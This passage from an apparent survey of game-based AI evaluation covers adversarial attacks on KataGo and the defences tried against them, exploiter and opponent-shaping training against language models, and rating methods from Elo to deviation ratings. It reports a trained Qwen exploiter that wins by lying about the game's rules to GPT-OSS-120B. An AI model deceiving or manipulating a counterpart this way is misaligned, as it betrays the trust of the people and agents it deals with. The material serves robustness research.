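| 10 million visits | Original | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. More search helps it against an opponent trained to exploit it, but KataGo still loses most games at 10 million visits, when each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The exploiter took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

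### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but programs of that strength should hardly ever lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. The exploiter was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing.

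People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the exploiter's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and once won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a program they can run themselves, then use it on one they can only play against.

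### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won 0 of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 V100 days against the updated program. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings.

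*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was this same defence, with more than twice as much of the special training. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network normally used in strong Go programs, in case the weakness came from that type of network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

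| Defence | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The first retrained attacker needed only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and the second used 26% of the power spent training its target. Tseng and colleagues measured the win rates at different search budgets, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The transformer's two figures, for example, come from 512 and 65,536 visits. At 65,536 visits, the attackers still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo and 42% against the program from the nine rounds.

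Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. Human players find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs didn't generalise from one to the next. In the "gift" attack, which isn't a variation on the ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

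Attacks did become harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program from the nine rounds, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, says that new attacks took more computing power than attacks on the undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the computing power needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

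The comparison between the table's two columns is important for an evaluator because someone who tested the defences only against earlier attackers would have concluded that the defences worked. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure in other multi-agent games, where robustness collapsed once the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

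The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

### Exploiters that sabotage themselves

In a zero-sum game, an exploiter gains whatever its opponent loses. When the players' interests partly coincide, an exploiter trained only to lower the tested system's score can do so by lowering both players' scores. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which a standard adversary reduced every tested system's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins. These scores give no information about the systems, because no strategy could have done better with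 such a partner.

The paper proposes a way to train "rational" adversaries, which don't simply sabotage the game. A system earned a reward of 4.6 when paired with one such adversary, compared with 240 when paired with a copy of itself. The system relied on both players moving around each other clockwise, and failed with a partner that didn't. This is a real weakness because a well-meaning partner might also go the other way.

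Another solution is to reward the exploiter for its own payoff and observe how the tested system's payoff changes. Researchers have used this method to look for weaknesses in language models that negotiate.

### Exploiting a frozen language model

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

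The two players earn the most in total, 100 points per round, when they are honest about their hands and let the winner take all ten coins. Each player then averages 50 points per round if they win equally often. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which earns 50 points for the winning hand and 5 for the losing hand, an average of 27.5. A greedy player does better than either average when its partner follows the honest arrangement, because it takes all the coins when it has the winning hand and half of them when it has the losing one.

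The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, as the exploiter. Its objective was to maximise its own points against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. It had only black-box access, meaning it could see its opponent's messages and choices but nothing else. After about 50 training steps it began to outscore the larger model, and the gap then widened. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. If it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Each training run took about 56 hours on a single H100 processor.

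The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, after about 150 steps and about $300 in access fees. That experiment was run once, compared with three times for GPT-OSS-120B. Both OpenAI models ran with low reasoning effort. The lie about scissors is crude, and a model given more time to reason might well catch it, so the result may not extend to stronger models or higher reasoning settings.

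### Training a model to reciprocate

The researchers also trained versions of Qwen that were much harder to exploit. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit the model gets for its action in round $t$:

$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

Here $A^1_t$ measures how much better the model did than usual, and $A^2_t$ is the same measure for its opponent. The constant $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for the model, the sum is positive and the model gets credit for actions that help its opponent, whereas if they have gone badly, it gets credit for actions that hurt the opponent. With $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and every run with that setting ended in greedy play.

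Average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating | Reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocating | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocating | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

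The reciprocating models lost little to greedy ones and took some advantage of models that always cooperated. When Piche and colleagues froze the reciprocating models and trained a new opponent to exploit each one, the opponent learned to cooperate.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this can happen. In Piche and colleagues' version, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a fixed opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while always cooperating earns 30. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32. An opponent can therefore exploit even tit-for-tat slightly when the number of rounds is fixed, but only by cooperating almost throughout.

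The evidence that the reciprocating models are safe is weaker than the evidence against GPT-OSS-120B, because it rests on one kind of exploiter failing to find a weakness. Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down.

### When the tested system keeps learning

So far the tested system has stayed frozen while the exploiter learns. If the tested system keeps learning from its games, an opponent can influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In an early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, an agent predicts how its actions will affect its opponent's next training update, which requires knowing how the opponent learns. Advantage Alignment is also an opponent-shaping method, although Piche and colleagues used it to train models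 that then stay fixed.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. One copy, the learner, updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own score. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five learner updates and trained on its total score over that whole period. It could therefore benefit from giving up points early if that made the learner easier to exploit later. The shaper was given the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes, but not the learner's weights or training method.

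| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. After training, the learner averaged 0.10 points per round, although it could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting.

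In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The learner could have guaranteed an average of 0 against any opponent by choosing heads or tails at random, but it lost nearly every round because its training had made it predictable in a way that the shaper could exploit. Evaluating a frozen copy of such a system can measure how exploitable it is now, but not how exploitable an opponent could make it as it learns.

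Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Ordinary learners usually chose hares and averaged 1.30 points. When one player was a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

The shaper had unusual control over the learner because it was the learner's only partner and supplied all of its training data. A commercial model that learns from many users would presumably be harder to steer. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model, in games with two possible moves and no conversation.

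### Typical games and chosen games

An exploiter's success is weak evidence of how often a system fails in ordinary use. People had used KataGo for practice and game analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before them. A player who uses it to review ordinary games may never see it misjudge a ring. Training against rare attacks may also weaken ordinary play. Wu kept the share of special positions small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games, while Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share of adversarial games and accepted that risk.

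The usual reply is that a real adversary chooses the untypical case. How much this matters depends on who the system will face. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time but wins only 3% of games against people who know an attack. If those people make up a fraction $q$ of its opponents, its overall win rate is

$$0.99(1-q) + 0.03q = 0.99 - 0.96q.$$

The program still wins about 98% of its games when 1 opponent in 100 knows the attack, but only 51% when half of them do. Its average over past games is a good estimate of its future win rate only if $q$, the share of opponents who know the attack, stays the same, and $q$ is likely to rise if people can make money by winning.

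Publishing an attack can make a system's weakness easier to exploit. The opponent that discovered the Go program KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones took thousands of processor days to train, but Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, needed only a record of that opponent's games to learn the attack.

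## From match results to ratings: cycles, copies and equilibrium weights

An exploiter tests one system at a time. Evaluators often have results from matches between dozens of systems and want to know which are best. They usually give each system a single rating, as chess federations do for players. This works well when strength alone decides matches, but it can mislead when systems beat each other in cycles or when the pool contains many near-copies of one system.

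### Treating a results table as a game

Suppose eight Go programs play each other many times, and an evaluator records every pair's win rate in a table. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei et al., 2019) explains how to treat such a table as a game, which researchers call an empirical game or meta-game. Two players each choose a program, and each player's payoff is their program's average result against the other player's choice. The strategies are whole AI systems, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them.

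Regret measures what a player could gain by switching. If $x$ is the list of the players' mixed strategies, player $i$'s regret for entrant $a$ is

$$\text{regret}_i(a, x) = u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x),$$

or how much more the player would earn by always entering $a$. At a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, no entrant has positive regret.

This condition is weaker than being unexploitable, because the table contains only the systems that somebody entered. For example, a table of matches between the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested would have given little sign of how exploitable they were. Adding the exploiter to the table would have changed the equilibrium.

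### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player $i$ a rating $R_i$. The predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives the stronger player a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance.

The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula in another form. Each player $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i$ and beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$, and $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$ converts strengths to Elo ratings. People tend to say "Bradley-Terry" when they fit all the results at once and "Elo" when they update ratings after every game. The update adds $K(S - \hat{p})$ to a player's rating, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance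 of winning, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player with a 64% chance of winning gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the fitted ratings make each entrant's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. If all pairs play equally often, a rating depends only on how much an entrant won, not on whom it beat, so very different tables of results can produce identical ratings.

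The formula fits a table exactly only if the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A has to beat C at 9 to 1. A table in which C beats A breaks this rule badly.

### A cycle and a copy

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each entrant averages 0, so all three tie. Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which draws with the original:

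| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Average payoff | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Copy of C** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

B now ranks first and A ranks last, although neither has changed. B ranks first because it now has two easy opponents instead of one.

Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to these results puts B 92 points above C and A 92 points below C. The formula then gives B a 74% chance of beating A, a match that B always loses. Even before the copy was added, the ratings hid the cycle, since they predicted 50% for matches with a certain winner. Adding the copy caused a separate failure, because it produced a ranking of A, B and C even though the results among them had not changed.

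The last column weights each entrant by how often an equilibrium player would choose it. Against that mixture, A earns 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, B earns −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and each version of C earns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so all the entrants tie again. A rating method is clone invariant if adding copies of an entrant doesn't change anyone else's rating.

Cycles also occur among real systems. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and one its policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. Elo ratings made the wrong program the favourite in two of the three pairings.

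A fairly simple fix works if the aim is only to predict results. Balduzzi and colleagues add two numbers to each program's rating to describe its position in a cycle, and the resulting formula picks the right favourite in all three pairings. But three numbers per program don't give a ranking, which is what most people want from a leaderboard.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' method for ranking, Nash averaging, works as follows:

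1. Make a payoff table in which $i$'s payoff against $j$ is the negative of $j$'s payoff against $i$, for example by subtracting each entrant's loss rate from its win rate.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an entrant.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
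4. Rate each entrant by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture.

In the example, a player can divide C's third between the two copies in any proportion and still be in equilibrium. The maximum-entropy rule divides it evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that the rule always selects exactly one equilibrium in these symmetric games, and that both players use the same mixture in it.

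If we add an entrant D that loses to everyone, it gets zero weight and a rating of −1, and the other ratings don't change. Adding a hundred copies of D wouldn't change them either. Under Elo, by contrast, a developer can raise a system's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use Nash averaging can include every entrant without first deciding which are redundant.

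The same method can rate systems on tasks. One player picks a system, and the other tries to pick a task on which it does badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to Atari video games in 2018 and found that human players tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had not yet surpassed human performance. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, find this use unsatisfying because it judges every system on the hardest tasks. The result is a kind of worst-case score, which may not suit someone choosing a system for everyday work.

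Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, an equilibrium can be very hard to compute, and different equilibria can give different ratings. In the bandwidth game, for example, two firms each buy High or Low equipment. The equilibrium in which both buy High gives High a regret of 0 and Low a regret of −1. The equilibrium in which both buy Low reverses these values, so which option is rated higher depends on which equilibrium is used.

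### Ranking by simulated evolution

Omidshafiei and colleagues add another objection to Nash equilibrium, which is that players who keep adapting to each other may never settle at one. They may instead go round a cycle indefinitely. Their method, α-Rank, rates entrants by how much time they would survive in such a process. For a two-player game in which both players have the same entrants to choose from, a simple version has four steps:

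1. Start with a population in which everyone plays the same entrant.
2. Very occasionally, switch one member to a different entrant at random.
3. Let members copy one another, with a bias towards the more successful, until the newcomer has either taken over or died out.
4. Work out the probability of takeover for every pair of entrants, and from these the share of time the population spends on each entrant in the long run. That share is the rating.

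The parameter α sets how strongly success influences copying. When a game has several seats, each seat has its own population, and *α^α-Rank* (2019) describes the process as a random walk over combinations of entrants. α-Rank can therefore handle games with many players and different roles. Its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations, but 20 entrants in a four-seat game already make 160,000 combinations.

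α-Rank handles cycles, but it isn't clone invariant. In the A, B, C cycle, its population spends a third of its time on each entrant. After the copy of C is added, two newcomers can displace A, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. With one population and very strong selection, it then spends 20% of its time on A, 40% on B and 20% on each version of C, so B ranks first again.

### Deviation ratings

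Marris and colleagues replaced Nash equilibrium with a looser concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, to get a clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players and any mix of interests.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be described using a mediator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player decides whether to follow the mediator's instruction or play a fixed strategy regardless. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by playing a fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently.

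In the bandwidth game, the mediator could toss a coin and tell both firms to buy High or both to buy Low. Following the instruction earns each firm 2 or 1, an average of 1.5. A firm that always buys High earns 2 or 0, an average of 1, and a firm that always buys Low earns 1. Either way, ignoring the mediator lowers the firm's average by 0.5, so the coin toss is an equilibrium.

Suppose the mediator uses distribution $\sigma$, and write $G_p(a)$ for player $p$'s payoff from the combination $a$. What player $p$ gains by always playing $a'$ is

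$$\delta_p^{\sigma}(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big].$$

The algorithm for deviation ratings looks for the distribution that makes these gains as small as possible:

1. Find a distribution that minimises the largest gain over all players and entrants. This is a linear program.
2. Some entrants' gains are now as low as the minimum allows. Record those gains as the entrants' ratings and hold them fixed.
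3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining entrants, and continue until everyone has a rating.

Marris and colleagues avoid the problem of selecting an equilibrium by using the minimum as the rating. Many distributions may reach this minimum, but its value is unique. Adding a copy doesn't change the minimum, because the copy has the same gain as the original under every distribution.

In the bandwidth game, the largest gain can't go below −0.5, and High and Low both receive that rating. Adding a copy of High makes High's average payoff 4/3 and Low's 1, but their deviation ratings stay equal. In a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant.

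Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, using results from August 2024. Two players each picked a model, and a third picked a task and scored higher when the task separated the two models. Elo and simple averaging gave almost identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared first place because each was strong on a different task, such as writing code or summarising. The tie is a sensible description of the data, but a buyer who has to pick one model must still decide which tasks matter.

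They also tested whether the ratings help a developer improve a population of systems. In a simulation, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a small group of randomly generated players with new ones. Selecting by either average payoffs or deviation ratings moved the group closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum.

### Language models and prompts as players

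Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena let users submit a prompt and vote on answers from two models, then compute ratings from the votes. Popular kinds of prompt therefore count for more. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of treating prompts, as well as models, as players in a game.

In their game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a score between −1 and 1. The rebel gets the negative of that score, or −1 if it chose the same model as the king. Without that rule, both could choose the same strong model, and no prompt would separate their answers. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's score. A model's rating is the king's regret for choosing it.

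The test used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Liu and colleagues computed one rating from a Nash equilibrium and another from a coarse correlated equilibrium. At first, both rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way by 250 added prompts, but it still ranked first under both equilibrium ratings with 500 added.

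The coarse correlated equilibrium also ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of GPT-4 joint first, whereas the Nash equilibrium had separated them. Both are reasonable equilibria of the same game, so the order of the top models depended on which one the analyst chose.

Equilibrium ratings are not automatically clone invariant, because the usual rule for choosing between equilibria favours an even spread of weight across entries and counts each copy separately. If there are two different prompts and someone adds eight copies of the second, an even spread gives the second prompt 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of spread that counts identical entries as one. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the rankings changed as copies were added. Their method does not guarantee exact invariance for near-copies, such as two wordings of the same question, although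 the rankings changed only gradually.

Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in a contest that it judged. Liu and colleagues warn that models may favour their own answers, so the ranking deserves little trust. The comparison between methods is more reliable because every method used the same judgements.

Whether repeated prompts are a flaw in the data is also debatable. If a thousand people ask for help with the same spreadsheet formula, their requests are redundant as a test of skill but good evidence of what people want. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they argue that voting methods protect a ranking only against copied models, and that an open leaderboard also needs protection against copied prompts. They also simulated developers who released whichever model would top the leaderboard. Under Elo, the models specialised in the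 skill that the prompts over-represented, whereas equilibrium ratings kept them more balanced.

### How errors in the table affect ratings

We have so far treated win rates as exact, but they are estimated from a limited number of games. When two entrants are closely matched, it takes about 400 games to reduce the 95% margin of error on a win rate to 5 percentage points, and about 10,000 to reduce it to 1. Those counts are for a single pair, and a pool of 39 systems contains 741 pairs.

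A small error in the measured win rate for one pairing moves an Elo rating only slightly, because the rating pools all of an entrant's results. The same error can change equilibrium weights greatly. If A and B are exactly even, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each of them half the weight. If luck makes A's measured win rate against B 50.1%, the only equilibrium puts all the weight on A.

Sometimes the ratings jump as well. Suppose a third entrant, D, loses 95% of its games to A but only 55% to B. When A appears slightly better than B, A beats every other entrant and takes all the weight, so Nash averaging gives D its payoff against A, which is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. When B appears slightly better, B takes all the weight and D's rating is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. The results of a few games between A and B can therefore move D's rating from one value to the other.

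The example also shows how a strong entrant can end up with no weight. An entrant that beats every other one gets all the equilibrium weight, however small its margins. This is a serious objection to methods that treat an entrant's weight as its score. It is less serious for Nash averaging and deviation ratings, which use payoffs. When A narrowly beats B, B gets no weight, but its rating is only 0.002 below A's.

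### Equilibrium ratings that depend on context

In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (September 2026), Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues proposed NashEval, a method meant to control these errors. It produces a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a language or a group of users, and treats the entrants with positive weight as the winners in that context.

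One reason to expect cycles here is that people disagree. Suppose one user prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Each has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dividing the data by context leaves very few comparisons in each table and none for many pairs. NashEval fills the gaps with a statistical model, then corrects the model's predictions using actual votes, giving more influence to comparisons that were unlikely to be shown. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, small errors in the underlying model then have only a second-order effect on how exploitable the learned equilibrium is.

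They also add a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique. If the penalty has strength $\kappa$, an error in the payoff table shifts the equilibrium by at most $1/\kappa$ times the size of the error.

The penalty that provides this stability can also let copies affect the result. A common choice of penalty discourages large weights, and two copies that share a weight incur a smaller penalty than one entrant with all of it. In the A, B, C example with the copy, a penalty of this kind with strength 1 changes the weights to about 27% for A, 36% for B and 18% for each version of C, and B leads again. A weaker penalty brings the weights closer to the clone-invariant solution but makes them more sensitive to error.

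### Spending matches where they are needed

An evaluator can reduce error by choosing matches carefully. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle do this on Game Arena, a platform where language models play ten games against each other.

For each game, the scheduler starts with a target number of matches for every pair, usually 20 with each model in the first seat. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far. For models $i$ and $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be the estimated difference in strength and $V_{ij}$ its variance. The scheduler's confidence that it has the two in the right order is

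$$q_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d_{ij}|}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The target stays in place until confidence passes 95%, then falls, slowly at first. With a target of 100 matches, a confidence of 98% reduces it to 78 and a confidence of 99% to 48. If later results lower the confidence, the target goes back up.

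Across 39 models, the scheduler ran 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%, and cut the cost from an estimated $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. The software mistakenly counted each match in the two team games as four results, so it underestimated the uncertainty in those games. In the eight other games, the scheduler saved 61.9% of matches. These percentages depend on the targets, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than by calculating how many matches they needed.

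To check the ranking's accuracy, they replayed an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played a full schedule of 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 of them. It ordered 1.10% of model pairs differently from the full tournament, compared with 2.08% when they spread the same number of games evenly. It also found the same top five as the full tournament in every run, compared with 54.5% of runs when games were spread evenly.

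They could make this comparison with real matches only for chess. Their other tests used simulated models with known true skills, which can't show how the scheduler handles cycles. That matters because the scheduler uses the Bradley-Terry model to decide which pairings are already settled. If an entrant loses to most opponents, the model will predict that it also loses to the leader, so the scheduler may allow few matches for that pairing even if the entrant would in fact win. The resulting table is good for producing Elo ratings, but it has the fewest matches for some of the pairings where an analyst would look for a cycle.

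Plomecka and colleagues give each of the ten games the same total weight in the overall rating, so that games with more matches don't dominate. They point out that this ignores redundancy between games. Five of the ten are board games with no hidden information, so half of the overall rating comes from them. Converting each match to a win, draw or loss also discards how much two models earned together, which matters in the bargaining game.

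### The case for plain Elo

Despite these problems, Elo is often a sensible choice. It is easy to compute and explain, and the difference between two ratings translates directly into a chance of winning. You can't work out who is likely to win a particular match from a Nash-averaging score of −0.1.

Experimental evidence also supports Elo. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms that repeatedly choose a task and two systems, receive the scores, and update a ranking. It measured how quickly each algorithm approached the correct ranking. Elo was consistently reliable, despite its known failures in theory. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method based on voting theory, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on real results from Atari programs.

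This experiment suits Elo in one respect, because its artificial data were noisy versions of a single correct ranking. If the true relationship is cyclic, there is no such ranking to recover, and the speed of convergence does not show whether a ranking is appropriate.

Which method is better depends on who chooses the opponents. When the matches in the table resemble the ones a system will face, the user wants its average result, and equilibrium weights would discard information about how common each opponent is. Opponents who can study the table will choose whichever entrant does best against the system, so a high average against the others gives no protection. An evaluator can easily check for this by publishing each system's result in its worst pairing next to its Elo rating, provided that pairing has had enough matches for the result to be reliable.

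## Language models in chess, poker and Werewolf

A language model plays chess through a harness, which is code that describes the position to the model, reads its answer and handles illegal moves. Two benchmarks with different harnesses can rank the same models differently, even in the same game.

Game Arena is the platform for which Google DeepMind and Kaggle built the match scheduler described earlier. It uses a similar harness for every game, in which the model receives the game's state and history as text and must return one action in a fixed format. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every model play every other. They used models available in February 2026, with no tools or extra training. Eleven models played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf, a game of deception between two teams.

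| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | −1.31% |
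| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

### Chess and illegal moves

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. The prompt gives the position and the moves so far, but doesn't list the legal moves. A model that tries an illegal move is told only that it was illegal, and may try again up to three times. If the fourth attempt is also illegal, the model loses the game.

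The Elo scale starts at 0 for the weakest model, so these ratings aren't comparable with human ratings. The two Gemini models were well ahead of the rest. The models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence, so a second tournament started from 20 popular openings. The ranking barely changed, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one memorised opening. In evaluations by the chess program Stockfish, the models were about level early on and the gaps appeared in the middle of the game.

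The weaker models also had trouble finding legal moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game and often more than ten, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, and a common error was leaving the king in check. The chess rating therefore partly measures how well a model keeps track of the board. A harness that listed the legal moves would probably help the weakest models most.

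### Poker with mirrored deals

In poker, a better player can easily lose a short match because of bad cards. Game Arena reduces this problem by dealing every sequence of hands twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped the second time. Suppose model A wins 10 big blinds with a pair of aces, and model B wins 14 with the same aces in the mirrored hand. A is down 4 over the two hands, and the luck of being dealt aces cancels out.

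More generally, let $s$ be A's advantage in skill, $L$ the luck of the deal, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ whatever other luck remains. A's average over the two hands is

$$\frac{(s + L + e_1) + (s - L + e_2)}{2} = s + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}.$$

Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, and each model played about 180,000 hands. Some luck remains because the models may bet differently the second time, which leads to different situations. Even with this many hands, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's win rate runs from 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands.

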